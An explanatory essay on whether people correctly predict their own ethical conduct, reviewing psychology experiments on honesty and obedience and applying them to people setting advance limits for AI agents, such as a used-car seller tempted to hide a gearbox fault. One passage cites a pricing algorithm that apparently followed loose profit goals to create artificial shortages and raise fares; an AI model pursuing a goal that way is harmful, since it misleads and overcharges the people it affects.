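# Whether people can predict how ethically they will act when they delegate to AI

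## What does a person predict when setting limits for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone and chooses at least some of the steps itself. People who set one up decide beforehand what it may and may not do, so they have to guess how they themselves will act later. Psychologists have compared people's predictions of their own moral behaviour with what they then did. People often predicted wrongly, usually expecting to behave better than they did but sometimes worse. More recent experiments have examined what people tell machines to do when they can gain from dishonesty.

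Suppose someone is selling a used car whose gearbox slips on cold mornings, a fault that a short test drive will not reveal. The seller wants $8,000, dislikes haggling, and sets up an agent to answer messages and agree on a price. Before the first buyer writes, the seller can decide whether the agent may hide the fault, by keeping quiet or by denying it when asked, and whether it may invent a rival buyer who has offered $7,800. Leaving both questions open is also a choice, because the agent will then have to deal with them during a conversation.

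Neither temptation is unusual. *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) cites an estimate that deception occurs in 30% to 100% of negotiations. That range is too wide to give a usable average, but even its lower end makes deception common.

### Four guesses about oneself

The seller's answers depend on several guesses, and each can be wrong independently of the others. One is about how the seller will feel when the buyer's gearbox fails a month later. The seller may expect to feel ashamed, or to feel very little because the agent did the talking.

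Another prediction is how the seller would act in person, such as whether they would mention the gearbox if they were standing in the driveway and the buyer asked whether anything was wrong with the car. A University of Utah news release, *We Aren't as Ethical as We Think We Are, Research Says* (2010), describes a similar case in which people know they should deal honestly with a client but may make misleading statements because they want to close the deal.

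The seller also predicts what instructions they will give the agent. This is a prediction even though the seller controls what goes into the set-up screen, because someone who says on Monday how they would instruct such an agent may instruct it differently on Saturday, when they are thinking about the price of the next car.

The last prediction is whether the seller will leave the disclosure rule unchanged after three weeks. By then only one interested buyer remains, who will pay $7,000 if the gearbox is sound. A person could correctly predict what they would do in the driveway and be wrong about this, or the reverse.

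Psychologists have names for two of these guesses. Affective forecasting is predicting what one will feel in a future situation, and *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews how people get it wrong. Moral forecasting is predicting whether one will act rightly in a future situation. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2011) compares it with moral action, which is what people do in the real situation. Someone who misjudges a future emotion may also misjudge the act it would prompt or prevent. But the two forecasts are separate, since the car seller could correctly foresee the shame and still be wrong about whether it would stop the lie.

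Ethical fading is a process rather than a prediction. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes how people can stop noticing the moral side of a decision, so that the decision looks like a business or technical choice. In the car sale, the question of whether the agent may deceive the buyer becomes a question of how much detail to put in the first message.

Rees and colleagues divide a negotiation into phases of prediction, action and recollection, and they argue that ethical fading is most likely during the action phase. A seller who delegates to an AI agent acts by setting it up, at a time when someone negotiating in person would still be predicting. Research on face-to-face negotiation cannot settle whether people setting up an agent think like forecasters, with their principles in view, or like bargainers, with money at stake.

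### How people set limits in 2026

The car seller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent, human or machine, acts. Advance limits are the rules, goals, prohibitions or permissions that a principal gives an agent before it starts work. The delegation interface is the means by which the principal instructs a machine, and interfaces differ in how directly they make the seller think about the gearbox.

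*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people instructed machines through four kinds of interface, each with a counterpart in the car sale. With explicit rules, the seller has to write down what the agent will answer when a buyer asks about faults. With example data, the seller picks a set of past sales for the agent to imitate, and some of those past sellers may have lied. With a goal dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" in the experiments, the seller chooses a setting without mentioning the gearbox. With plain language, the seller can write anything from "tell every buyer about the gearbox" to "get me the best price you can".

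Giving an AI system only a goal can lead to dishonest behavior, as some businesses have already seen. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes a ride-sharing company's pricing algorithm that encouraged drivers to relocate, which created an artificial shortage and raised fares. The institute thinks such systems were probably following loosely defined profit goals, not explicit instructions to cheat.

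Private sellers already have a simple version of the car seller's tool. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced automatic replies for Facebook Marketplace, its service for second-hand sales. When a buyer asks whether an item is available, Meta's AI can draft and send an answer using the description, availability, pick-up location and price in the listing. Sellers can switch on, preview and edit these replies while creating the listing. In practice, the listing largely serves as the advance limit. If a seller leaves the gearbox fault out of the description, the replies will draw on a text that omits it, even though the seller never told the software to hide anything.

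Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a full negotiation. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees to trade their belongings through agents built on its Claude models. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what price, and in what bargaining style. After the interview, the employees could not step in. In the market whose results counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

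Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic had allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Anyone who expected such instructions to get better results was therefore wrong about the agents rather than about themselves. The project also provides little evidence about temptation. The median item cost $12 and the other party was a colleague, so a lie would have gained almost nothing.

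Software developers set limits in much finer detail. In Claude Code, a programming agent, they can list actions that the agent may take freely, actions that need approval and actions that it may not take. A prohibition overrides any permission that covers the same action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program around the model enforces these rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Developers can change a rule while the agent is working, and the change applies from the agent's next use of a tool. When the program stops to ask for approval, it often offers a "yes" that also tells it not to ask about that kind of command again, so developers can easily loosen a rule while approving a single action.

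The person who gives an AI agent a task is seldom the only one who sets its limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which the company's models follow its published rules, along with applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The developer of a car-selling app could therefore forbid the agent to invent rival buyers, whatever the seller preferred.

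*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a market in which both the seller and the buyer use agents. The seller may restrict discounts or ban the use of certain data, and the buyer may cap spending. In this model, a seller and buyer can adopt the same fairness rule and still fail to trade because their agents estimate the value of the goods differently. Even a seller who knows themselves perfectly could therefore be surprised by the effect of a limit.

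### Prediction, intention, preference and commitment

Suppose the seller types "always tell buyers about the gearbox". This instruction is neither true nor false, and it could reflect several states of mind. The seller may prefer getting $6,500 honestly to getting $8,000 by deceit. The seller may intend to keep the rule until the car is sold. Or the seller may predict, with 90% confidence, that the rule will still be there on the day of the sale.

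Someone who breaks an intention has shown a lack of resolve, but they have mispredicted their behaviour only if they also expected to keep it. Rees and colleagues cite earlier research in which negotiators tended to change their intended behaviour during a negotiation. A seller who knew of that research could firmly intend to keep the rule and still predict only a 50% chance of doing so.

People may answer a survey question such as "Would you tell the buyer?" with a prediction of what they would do, a resolution to do it, or a statement of their values. Researchers who compare the answers with later behaviour treat them all as predictions, so some of the error they find may come from people who weren't trying to predict anything.

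A binding commitment, usually called a commitment device, is an external arrangement that penalises or prevents later departure from a choice made now. A typed rule that the seller can delete from a phone in ten seconds is not one. The limits in Project Deal were binding because the owners had no way to intervene. In Claude Code, developers can edit their own rules mid-task, but an organisation can also fix certain restrictions in managed settings that its developers cannot override.

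Once a limit is binding, the buyer no longer depends on the seller's prediction of their own resolve. That prediction still affects whether the seller accepts the limit, since people who feel sure of their resolve have little reason to bind themselves. Wilson and Gilbert observe that people often avoid binding commitments that would have left them more satisfied, as when shoppers pay more for clothes they can return. Their observation is about satisfaction, and extending it to honesty would require separate evidence.

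### Three gaps

A single seller's error is hard to interpret, so researchers usually compare shares of a group. In an invented example with three comparable groups of 100 car sellers, 90 in the first group predict that they would tell a buyer about the gearbox in person. The second group sells in person, and 70 tell the buyer. The third group uses agents, and 55 give honest instructions at set-up. After three weeks without a sale, 45 of the third group have honest instructions in place. The gaps between successive figures are 20, 15 and 10 percentage points.

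| Gap | Subtraction | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | Share who predict they will act honestly, minus share who do | 90% − 70% = 20 points |
| Delegation gap | Share who act honestly themselves, minus share who give a machine honest instructions | 70% − 55% = 15 points |
| Revision gap | Share with honest limits at first set-up, minus share with honest limits at a later setting made after experience | 55% − 45% = 10 points |

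Each gap can also be negative. A negative prediction gap means that people judged themselves too harshly, and a negative revision gap means that they tightened their agents' limits over time. The subtraction gives only the net change, so a revision gap of 10 points could mean that ten sellers dropped the disclosure rule, or that 25 dropped it and 15 others added it.

The delegation gap can't be inferred from the prediction gap, even though both are calculated using the 70 sellers who are honest in person. If 70 sellers in the third group had given honest instructions, the delegation gap would be zero. If 85 had, it would be minus 15, and the agents' limits would be closer to the flattering forecast than to conduct in person. The prediction gap would be 20 points in both cases.

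Teper and colleagues compared forecasts of cheating on a test with actual cheating, but no machine acted for anyone. Köbis and colleagues compared people who reported die rolls themselves with people who had a machine report for them, but the comparison involved no forecasts. Neither result shows how well people predict what they will ask a machine to do.

Adding the two gaps does not show how accurately people predict their own honesty when they delegate. In the invented example, the gaps add up to 35 points, the difference between the 90 sellers who predict they will be honest in person and the 55 who instruct an agent honestly. Adding gaps from separate studies would require similar people, similar temptations and the same definition of honesty. Even within the example, the sum compares predictions about a conversation in the driveway with instructions given to an agent. If someone had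 asked the sellers about the set-up screen, perhaps only 60 would have predicted giving honest instructions, an error of five points.

Measuring the revision gap requires evidence from people who return to their settings after something has happened. An experiment that ends when the participant starts the agent cannot detect it. When nobody can change the limits, as in Project Deal, the gap is zero by design, which doesn't show that people would have kept their limits if they could have changed them.

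## Do people overestimate how ethically they will act?

In several well-known experiments, people predicted that they would act better than others in the same situation actually did, often by a wide margin. The experiments deal with generosity, courage and cruelty as well as honesty, so in this section the prediction gap covers any act that seems right. None of the experiments involved a machine. In some other settings, people have behaved better than they predicted.

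### What people predicted and what they did

The study with the mildest temptation, ignoring a charity, was Epley and Dunning (2000), *Feeling "holier than thou"*. It asked students at Cornell University about an upcoming sale of daffodils for the American Cancer Society. Of these students, 83% predicted they would buy at least one flower, and on average the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. Only 43% bought one, a prediction gap of 40 percentage points.

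Some of that gap may have little to do with ethics, since a student can forget the sale or never pass the stall. Epley and Dunning also studied a donation that nobody could forget. People received $5 for taking part in a study and could give some of it to charity on the spot. Forecasters predicted that they would give $2.44 on average and that others would give $1.83. People who actually received the money gave an average of $1.53.

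Predictions were further off when acting well meant confronting someone. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether they thought it important for women to wear bras to work. Of the women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, 16% said they would walk out, and 6% said they would report him.

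The researchers also advertised a research assistant job and interviewed 50 women for it. The interviewer asked half of them the same three questions, mixed in with 13 ordinary ones, while a hidden camera recorded. All 25 answered every question, and nobody walked out or reported the interviewer. Nine asked him why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when they could ask their own questions.

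The women who imagined the interview were also wrong about how they would feel. Among them, 27% expected to feel angry and 2% expected to feel afraid. In the real interviews, 16% reported anger and 40% reported some fear, and the more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer. Nerves about the interview don't explain the fear, because the other 25 applicants were less afraid when asked questions that were just as surprising but not sexual, such as whether people found them morbid.

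Woodzicka and LaFrance's experiment is evidence that people overestimate how defiant they will be, which is different from overestimating how honest they will be. Staying polite to someone who can give you a job is not a moral failing, though Woodzicka and LaFrance worried that juries treat it as one.

People who saw someone else insulted were also less defiant than forecasters expected. In 2009, Kerry Kawakami, a psychologist at York University in Toronto, and three colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers waited in a room with two actors, a Black man and a white man. The Black man bumped the white man's knee on his way out. The white man then either said nothing or made a racist remark, and each volunteer later chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. According to Discover's *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, half of the 120 volunteers went through this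 and the other half predicted how they would react.

Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* reports that 75% of the people who read about the incident and 83% of those who watched it on video predicted that they would choose the Black man. Of those who were in the room, 71% chose the white man who had made the remark, or 63% according to YFile, York University's news service. The gap between predicted and actual choices is between 38 and 54 percentage points, depending on the figures used.

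The forecasters expected to be very upset, but those in the room who heard the remark felt little worse than a control group who heard none, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Choosing a partner is a fairly weak test of principle, though. National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* notes that the experimenters never asked anyone to confront the man, and that a volunteer could have disapproved of him and still thought him the better partner.

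*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes a temptation closer to the car seller's, because participants were asked to hide a risk from the people who would bear it. At the University of Palermo, an experimenter told students that 24 hours of sensory deprivation had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations in earlier volunteers. He said he had forbidden some of them to leave and now planned to repeat the study for 72 hours, and he admitted that his career mattered more to him than anyone's safety. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message to attract recruits, using a word such as "exciting" or "superb" and leaving out the harmful effects.

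Of the 100 students who faced this request alone, 21 refused. Another 100 read a detailed description of the procedure, and 86 of them said they would refuse.

The two researchers had first tried the request in the Netherlands, in a 2012 study with Paul van Lange. The 149 Dutch students could also report the experimenter by putting a form for the university's ethics committee in a mailbox. 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. In a separate group of 138 students, 4% predicted they would write the message, and about 65% predicted they would report him.

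The widest gap comes from an experiment in which people could pay to spare a stranger electric shocks. In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012), 20 people in Cambridge each received £20. They had just met the stranger, who was working with the researchers, and had felt a mild sample shock themselves. In each of 20 rounds, they could pay £1 to cancel the shock or less to weaken it. They then watched a film of the stranger's hand, which they believed was live. Any money left at the end could grow up to tenfold, to a maximum of £200.

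All 20 kept some of the money, on average £12.52 of the original £20. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do. Only 7% of them said they would keep any money, and the average was £1.53.

People in the real task could have acted selfishly because they thought the shocks were fake, so the researchers left out four people who doubted the set-up. Among the 15 most convinced participants, the average was still £11.75.

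### How large is the gap?

| Situation | What counts as acting well | Predicted | Did | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daffodil sale | Buying at least one flower | 83% | 43% | 40 points |
| Job interview | Refusing to answer a harassing question | 68% | 0% | 68 points |
| Racist remark | Choosing the Black man as a partner | 75–83% | 29–37% | 38–54 points |
| Misleading message, Netherlands | Refusing or reporting the experimenter | 96% | 23% | 73 points |
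| Misleading message, Italy | Refusing | 86% | 21% | 65 points |
| Shocks for money | Keeping none of the money | 93% | 0% | 93 points |

These numbers depend heavily on which act one counts. In the job interview study, 62% of the women who imagined the questions said they would ask the interviewer why he had asked the question or tell him it was out of place. In the real interviews, 40% did so, including those who waited until the end. On that measure, the gap is 22 points instead of 68.

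The 93-point gap in the shock experiment exaggerates the error. The short description asked forecasters whether they would spend the £20 or keep it. Their answers had the same average and spread as if two people had kept everything and 24 had kept nothing. Participants in the real task could compromise in every round, and someone who gave up £19 of the £20 still counted as having kept money. Measured in money, forecasters expected to give up about 92% of the £20, and participants gave up about 37%.

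Small changes in the situation also greatly affected how people behaved. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo ran a version of the Palermo experiment in which two other students, both working with the researchers, objected aloud and refused to write the message, and 76% of participants refused too. When the experimenter also demanded that participants attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused. When he only mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% did. The forecast of 86% was 65 points too high for someone alone, but would have been ten points too high for someone sitting beside two objectors.

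### Are people better at predicting others?

The Cornell students made two forecasts about the daffodils that could not both be right. Both forecasts covered the same group of students, so if 83% were going to buy a flower, the estimate that 56% of others would was much too low. Epley and Dunning wanted to know which forecast was wrong. People might feel more generous than others because they are too cynical about others, or because they overestimate their own generosity.

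The results mostly support the second explanation. Students' estimates were 13 points too high for others and 40 points too high for themselves. In the donation study, people overestimated others' gifts by 30 cents and their own by 91 cents. An article in The Psychologist (2014) describes the same self-flattery in forecasts about voting and about cooperating with a partner in an experiment. According to the article, people generally forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

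The Cornell students seem to have known roughly how people behave but made an exception for themselves. Their prediction that 56% of students would buy a flower was fairly close. If they had misunderstood human nature, their predictions about themselves and about other students should both have been badly wrong.

People are much worse at predicting others in situations they have never seen. The Dutch forecasters also guessed how a typical student at their university would respond to the request for a misleading message. They predicted that about 19% would write it, but 77% did. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 people whether participants would be kinder when the shocks and money were real or when they only imagined them, and 74% wrongly expected more kindness when everything was real.

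Experts have also overestimated how ethically people will act. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which an authority told people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. According to Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, psychiatrists predicted that 1% would obey to the end, but about 65% did.

Subtracting the error people make about others from the error they make about themselves gives a rough measure of how much they treat themselves as exceptions. The Dutch forecasters underestimated compliance by 58 points for the typical student and by 73 points for themselves, a difference of only 15 points, so they mainly misjudged how people respond when an authority asks for something wrong. In the Cornell daffodil study, the error was 13 points for others and 27 points larger for themselves, so those students mainly misjudged themselves.

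The car seller could make either mistake. Most people have some idea of how private sellers behave, but few have seen many people set up an AI agent to bargain for them.

### Comparing different people

Most of these experiments compare one group's predictions with another group's conduct. This is a sensible design, because asking people to predict their behavior can change it. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) telephoned students shortly before an election and asked some of them whether they would vote. All of those students said yes, and they voted at a higher rate than students who were not asked. Where this effect occurs, an experimenter who has the same people predict and then act will underestimate the gap between prediction and conduct.

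Separate groups avoid that problem, but they may differ in ways that affect the result. The harassment study did not randomly assign women to imagine the interview or attend it. The women who imagined it were all aged 18 to 21, while the applicants had answered an advertisement and were as old as 39. In the shock experiment, 18 of the 26 forecasters were women, compared with 9 of the 20 people who faced the real choice. FeldmanHall and colleagues still found a large difference after adjusting for gender. But they had recruited the second group for a study of economic decisions, while the forecasters imagined a psychology experiment, so money may have seemed more important to one group than to the other.

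This objection mostly doesn't apply to the Palermo experiment, because Bocchiaro and Zimbardo assigned students to groups at random. Random assignment also lets us estimate how many students would mispredict their own behavior. If 86% would predict that they would refuse and only 21% would refuse, then at least 65% would predict a refusal but write the message. The share can't exceed 79%, because only 79% wrote it. These limits are approximate because of sampling error, but most students like these would still have been wrong about themselves.

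The obedience result is also the best replicated. In the Netherlands, 23% of participants defied the experimenter, compared with 21% in Italy, even though the Dutch students could also report him. However, the same two researchers worked on both studies, and all the participants were students. For prejudice, the support comes from a review, *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019), which found that people often overestimate how strongly acts of racism and sexism will affect them.

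*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports an experiment in which people answered hypothetical dilemmas and also made a real choice between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it. They did not know that the shock was fake. Their hypothetical answers did not predict what they chose. But those answers were not forecasts of what they would do with the mice, so the finding is evidence of a weak link between hypothetical and real choices and does not show that people overestimated how ethically they would act.

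### Were the forecasters describing their ideals?

People asked "What would you do?" may state their values instead of predicting their behavior, and some forecasters may have known that they would act less ethically than they said.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo accept that their own question may have suggested to readers that something was wrong and that they should do something out of the ordinary. Most of those who predicted a refusal gave moral reasons. The students who met the experimenter may instead have liked him and thought of the message as a favour to him.

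Two other psychologists, Eliot Smith and Diane Mackie, suggested a related explanation for the racism experiment, the Yale Daily News reports. People who read about or watched the incident may have thought of themselves as "egalitarians" and predicted their feelings accordingly, while someone in the room might have thought of themselves mainly as a student taking part in a study. On this account, the forecasters were sincere, but they would not have thought of themselves the same way in the room.

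Woodzicka and LaFrance tried to keep the women from stating ideals by telling them to write how they thought they would react, "not how you think you should react". Even so, 68% predicted that they would refuse to answer a question. Some may have ignored the instruction, but it makes the result harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding of what they were asked to predict.

The Dutch guesses about other people are stronger evidence of a real error. A student who predicts what a typical student would do is not describing their own ideals and has little reputation to protect, yet those guesses were off by 58 points. The objection is more convincing for the daffodil predictions, because the guesses about others were nearly right. Much of the error in students' predictions about themselves could come from saying what they hoped to do.

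Paying people for accurate forecasts would give them a reason to set their ideals aside when predicting their own behavior. Woodzicka and LaFrance, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, and FeldmanHall and colleagues did not do this. It would be difficult when one group forecasts and another acts, because a forecaster who never attends the interview has no conduct to compare with the forecast. If the same people forecast and then act, the payment could change how they act. Someone who predicts they will be honest, and will earn £10 if they are right, has a new reason to be honest.

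FeldmanHall and colleagues made the hypothetical question more lifelike. They tried a longer description, then a version in which people worked through all 20 rounds on a computer, and finally one in which 15 people also met the stranger and felt the sample shock. The money and shocks were imaginary in all three versions. People kept more money with each change, and in the final version they kept about as much as people whose choices were real.

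The 15 people in the final version did not give generous answers, so hypothetical answers are not always statements of ideals. Their answers suggest that the bare description caused much of the original gap. But they knew that the money and the victim were imaginary, so they may have matched the real participants' choices without facing the same moral conflict.

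## When do people act better than they predicted?

The prediction gap is negative when people act more honestly than they predicted. The clearest case is an arithmetic test that Teper and colleagues gave to students at the University of Toronto. The students cheated far less than other people expected to cheat if they took the test themselves. Later researchers found that people in much larger groups also overestimated how much they would cheat, but this error disappeared when the researchers tested a different kind of cheating.

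### The arithmetic test

The 67 students had an average age of 20 and took part for course credit. Everyone saw the same 15 sums, each a tedious string of additions and subtractions. The experimenters promised the test-takers $5 for ten or more correct answers, and told them that a glitch in the software would show the answer to any sum if they pressed the space bar. The test-takers believed that nobody could find out whether they had pressed it.

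The forecasters learned about the glitch and the prize but did not solve any of the sums. They went through them one at a time and said whether they would look at each answer. A control group took the test with no way to cheat.

On average, the test-takers looked up 0.96 answers, and the forecasters predicted that they would look up 4.82. This comparison involved only 39 people, but a pilot study with 127 people produced a gap of almost the same size, even though its forecasters made a single prediction for the whole test.

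### Did emotion keep the test-takers honest?

Teper and colleagues suspected that a real chance to cheat causes feelings that forecasters don't have. All the students wore sensors, and before the test the experimenter falsely told them that the recording had stopped. The sensors measured how strongly the heart contracted and how often the palms sweated. They also measured respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the rise and fall of the heart rate with each breath, which reflects parasympathetic nervous system activity.

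All three measures were higher in the test-takers than in the forecasters. The test-takers also differed from the control group in heart contraction and respiratory sinus arrhythmia, so the strain of doing arithmetic does not explain the result. The difference in sweating between the test-takers and the control group was not statistically significant, although the same researchers later wrote in The Jury Expert, a publication about jury trials, that it was.

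The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap the students' bodily responses could account for. They measured how much the real temptation changed those responses and how closely the responses went with less cheating, then estimated how much of the gap would remain between people with the same responses. The gap fell from 5.59 sums to 1.34 after allowing for sweating and respiratory sinus arrhythmia together, so at face value these responses account for about three-quarters of it.

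That estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the part of the gap that the two measures explain runs from 0.45 to 11.89 sums, so they could explain less than a tenth of the gap or all of it. Respiratory sinus arrhythmia was significant by itself, but sweating was not. The analysis left out heart contraction because it had not explained a significant part of the gap.

The direction of cause is also unclear. Honesty could have produced some of the bodily response, because a student who looks up an answer has less arithmetic to do and may stay calmer as a result.

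A follow-up, *Errors in Moral Forecasting* (Teper, Tullett and colleagues, 2015), addressed part of this problem with false feedback suggesting to forecasters that they were highly aroused. Forecasters again predicted much more cheating than took place, but the feedback brought their predictions closer to what people did. In a second study, forecasters who attributed their arousal to an unrelated cause predicted more cheating. In a third, people who were generally more aware of their emotions predicted less.

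The false feedback is better evidence than the mediation analysis because the experimenters themselves changed the supposed cause. It shows that a sense of arousal affects predictions, but it doesn't show that arousal keeps people honest when they face a real temptation.

In *Listen to your heart* (2013), Jun Gu and colleagues tested whether hearing a false heartbeat changes how ethically people act. According to *The Psychologist*, they asked 86 students to try out heart-monitoring equipment, which played a false heartbeat of either 60 or 96 beats a minute through headphones. Students who heard the fast heartbeat were more likely to volunteer for a good cause. In another experiment, people who heard a fast heartbeat were less likely to lie for their own gain. The heartbeat had less influence on deception when people were mindful.

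### Does the result hold outside Toronto?

Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad of NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, repeated the arithmetic test as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before they collected data. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, gives the results. They ran two experiments online, the first with 1,839 participants from the general population of Canada and the second with 1,381 from that of the United States.

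The forecasting error appeared in both countries, with d = 0.69 in Canada and d = 0.72 in the United States. In Toronto, d was 0.98. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If cheating followed a bell curve, a d of 0.7 would mean that the average forecaster predicted more cheating than about 76% of test-takers committed. That percentage is only a rough guide, because most people's counts are close to zero and don't follow a bell curve.

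Bø and Sjåstad did not find the error when they used a "mind game" in the Canadian experiment. *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) describes a game of this type, in which participants think of a number, watch a die roll, and report whether they guessed correctly, with a small bonus for a correct guess.

Nobody can catch an individual liar in such a game, but researchers can estimate how many people in a group lied. Among 600 players, about 100 should guess correctly by luck. If 300 say they did, about 200 of the 500 who guessed wrong must have lied.

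In the mind game, the difference between predicted and actual dishonesty was φ = 0.03. This statistic measures the association between two yes-or-no variables, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For two groups of equal size, 0.03 means a difference of at most three percentage points. So the Canadians' predictions about themselves were about right, on average, in the mind game, but much too pessimistic on the arithmetic test.

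In the American experiment, Bø and Sjåstad also tried to correct the forecasters' error, but their intervention had practically no effect (d = 0.01, or a hundredth of a standard deviation). The error is therefore not easy to correct, even though false feedback about arousal reduced it in the 2015 study.

Participants in both countries overestimated how much they would cheat, but they predicted that other people would cheat much more. NHH's *About time* (2025) reports that their predictions about others were also too high. The Cornell students who overestimated their own generosity also thought they were better than their peers. People who consider themselves more ethical than others can therefore either underestimate or overestimate how ethically they will act.

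People are also pessimistic about others in games where a lie leaves no trace. Dolan reports on 11 experiments that Sjåstad and two colleagues ran with 7,340 participants, all in the United States. Most used the die game. Participants overestimated the share of cheats whether or not they had cheated themselves, by 13.6 percentage points on average. About 30% of participants cheated, while a separate group of 285 managers guessed 55% on average.

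The Dutch students in the misleading-message experiment made the opposite error, expecting far fewer of their peers to comply than actually did. People may overestimate how often others misbehave in private and underestimate how often they do so when an authority asks them to.

### Inaccurate without being flattering

People can also mispredict what they will do when it isn't clear which choice is more ethical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 192 students 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would divert a painful shock from five mice to one. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press it. Of the students facing real mice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would.

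Whether the students acted better or worse than the others expected depends on one's moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would say they acted better because fewer mice would suffer. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one animal to spare others would say they acted worse. Neither choice is plainly wrong in the way that looking up answers on a test for money is, so the 18-point difference is evidence that the predictions were inaccurate, not that they were flattering.

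The hypothetical answers that failed to predict the real choice were ratings of how acceptable it was to sacrifice one victim to save several. Students rated ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two before facing the mice. Those who found the sacrifice more acceptable had higher odds of pressing the button, by a factor of 1.35, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Among students who only imagined the mice, the factor was 2.14 and statistically significant.

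The ratings did predict how the students felt. Those who found sacrifice more acceptable reported less doubt and less discomfort about the real decision.

Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. In reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculated that their study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imaginary version. The study could have missed a weaker link. Each student also made only one real choice, and *Beyond Trolleyology* points out that single observations contain a lot of measurement error.

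### What decides the direction of the error?

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some forecasts are too flattering and others too harsh.

| Situation | What the worse option required | Did someone present want it? | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daffodil sale | Doing nothing | No | Too flattering |
| Harassing job interview | Answering a question | Yes | Too flattering |
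| Misleading message | Writing the message | Yes | Too flattering |
| Arithmetic test | Pressing a key | No | Too harsh |
| Mind game | Reporting a false guess | No | About right |

In The Jury Expert, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould suggest that people overestimate themselves when acting well requires them to do something. Almost everyone says they would pull a child from a burning car, but intense arousal may make them freeze. On the arithmetic test, freezing would have kept participants honest. The researchers did not test this idea, and it only partly fits the other experiments. In the Dutch and Italian misleading-message experiments, students had to write something to do wrong, and most did. The students with the mice did not freeze either. They rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, yet more pressed the button than the hypothetical answers suggested.

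Another untested possibility is that people overestimate how much effort they will make to do the right thing. This would help explain why fewer people bought charity daffodils than predicted they would. But on the arithmetic test, cheating took less effort than doing the sums, and most of the time the students did the sums anyway.

The chance of getting caught may matter too. Test-takers might worry that the software was recording them despite the assurances, while forecasters accept that it isn't. This would explain why the error disappeared in the mind game, where only the player can know whether they lied. But Bø and Sjåstad changed the whole task, so another difference between the tasks could explain their result.

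Researchers have tested how social pressure affects conduct, but not how well people account for it when predicting their own. In Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's study, far more people refused when two other students objected, but the forecasters predicted only what they would do alone. Social pressure could explain why people overestimated how well they would act in the interview and misleading message studies, but not why they made the same error in the daffodil study, where no one was urging students to keep their money.

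Strength of emotion has the most direct support, which comes from the false-feedback experiments on both predictions and conduct. But emotion alone does not determine whether people act better or worse than they predicted, because it can lead to either. Fear seems to have kept the job applicants from challenging their interviewer, while nervousness may have kept the Toronto students from cheating.

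A larger reward could also lead people to cheat more than they predicted. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?*, Teper suggests that excitement about winning $100 might override the nervousness people feel about cheating for $5. This, too, was a suggestion for future research, not a finding.

### Which of these conditions apply to setting up an agent?

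Someone who sets up an agent to sell a car usually does so alone, which makes the situation more like the arithmetic test than the job interview. But the seller stands to gain far more than $5, and Teper expected the error to reverse when people have more to gain. The seller's instructions may also leave a written record, unlike a guess in the mind game.

Whether a seller has to act to deceive a buyer depends on the delegation interface. With explicit rules, a seller who wants the agent to deny the gearbox fault has to write that instruction, an action like pressing the space bar. With automatic replies based on the listing, the seller can hide the fault by doing nothing, and being honest takes an extra step, as it did at the daffodil sale. If this difference matters, the same seller could underestimate how honest they would be with explicit rules and overestimate how honest they would be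 with automatic replies.

The seller may feel more like a forecaster. Nobody is asking about the gearbox yet, so the seller may feel little of the nervousness that comes with lying to someone's face. In Toronto, the forecasters were calmer than the test-takers and predicted about five times as much cheating as the test-takers committed. A calm seller might similarly allow an agent to tell a lie that the seller would not tell in person. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments gave instructions to a machine.

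## Why do moral predictions go wrong?

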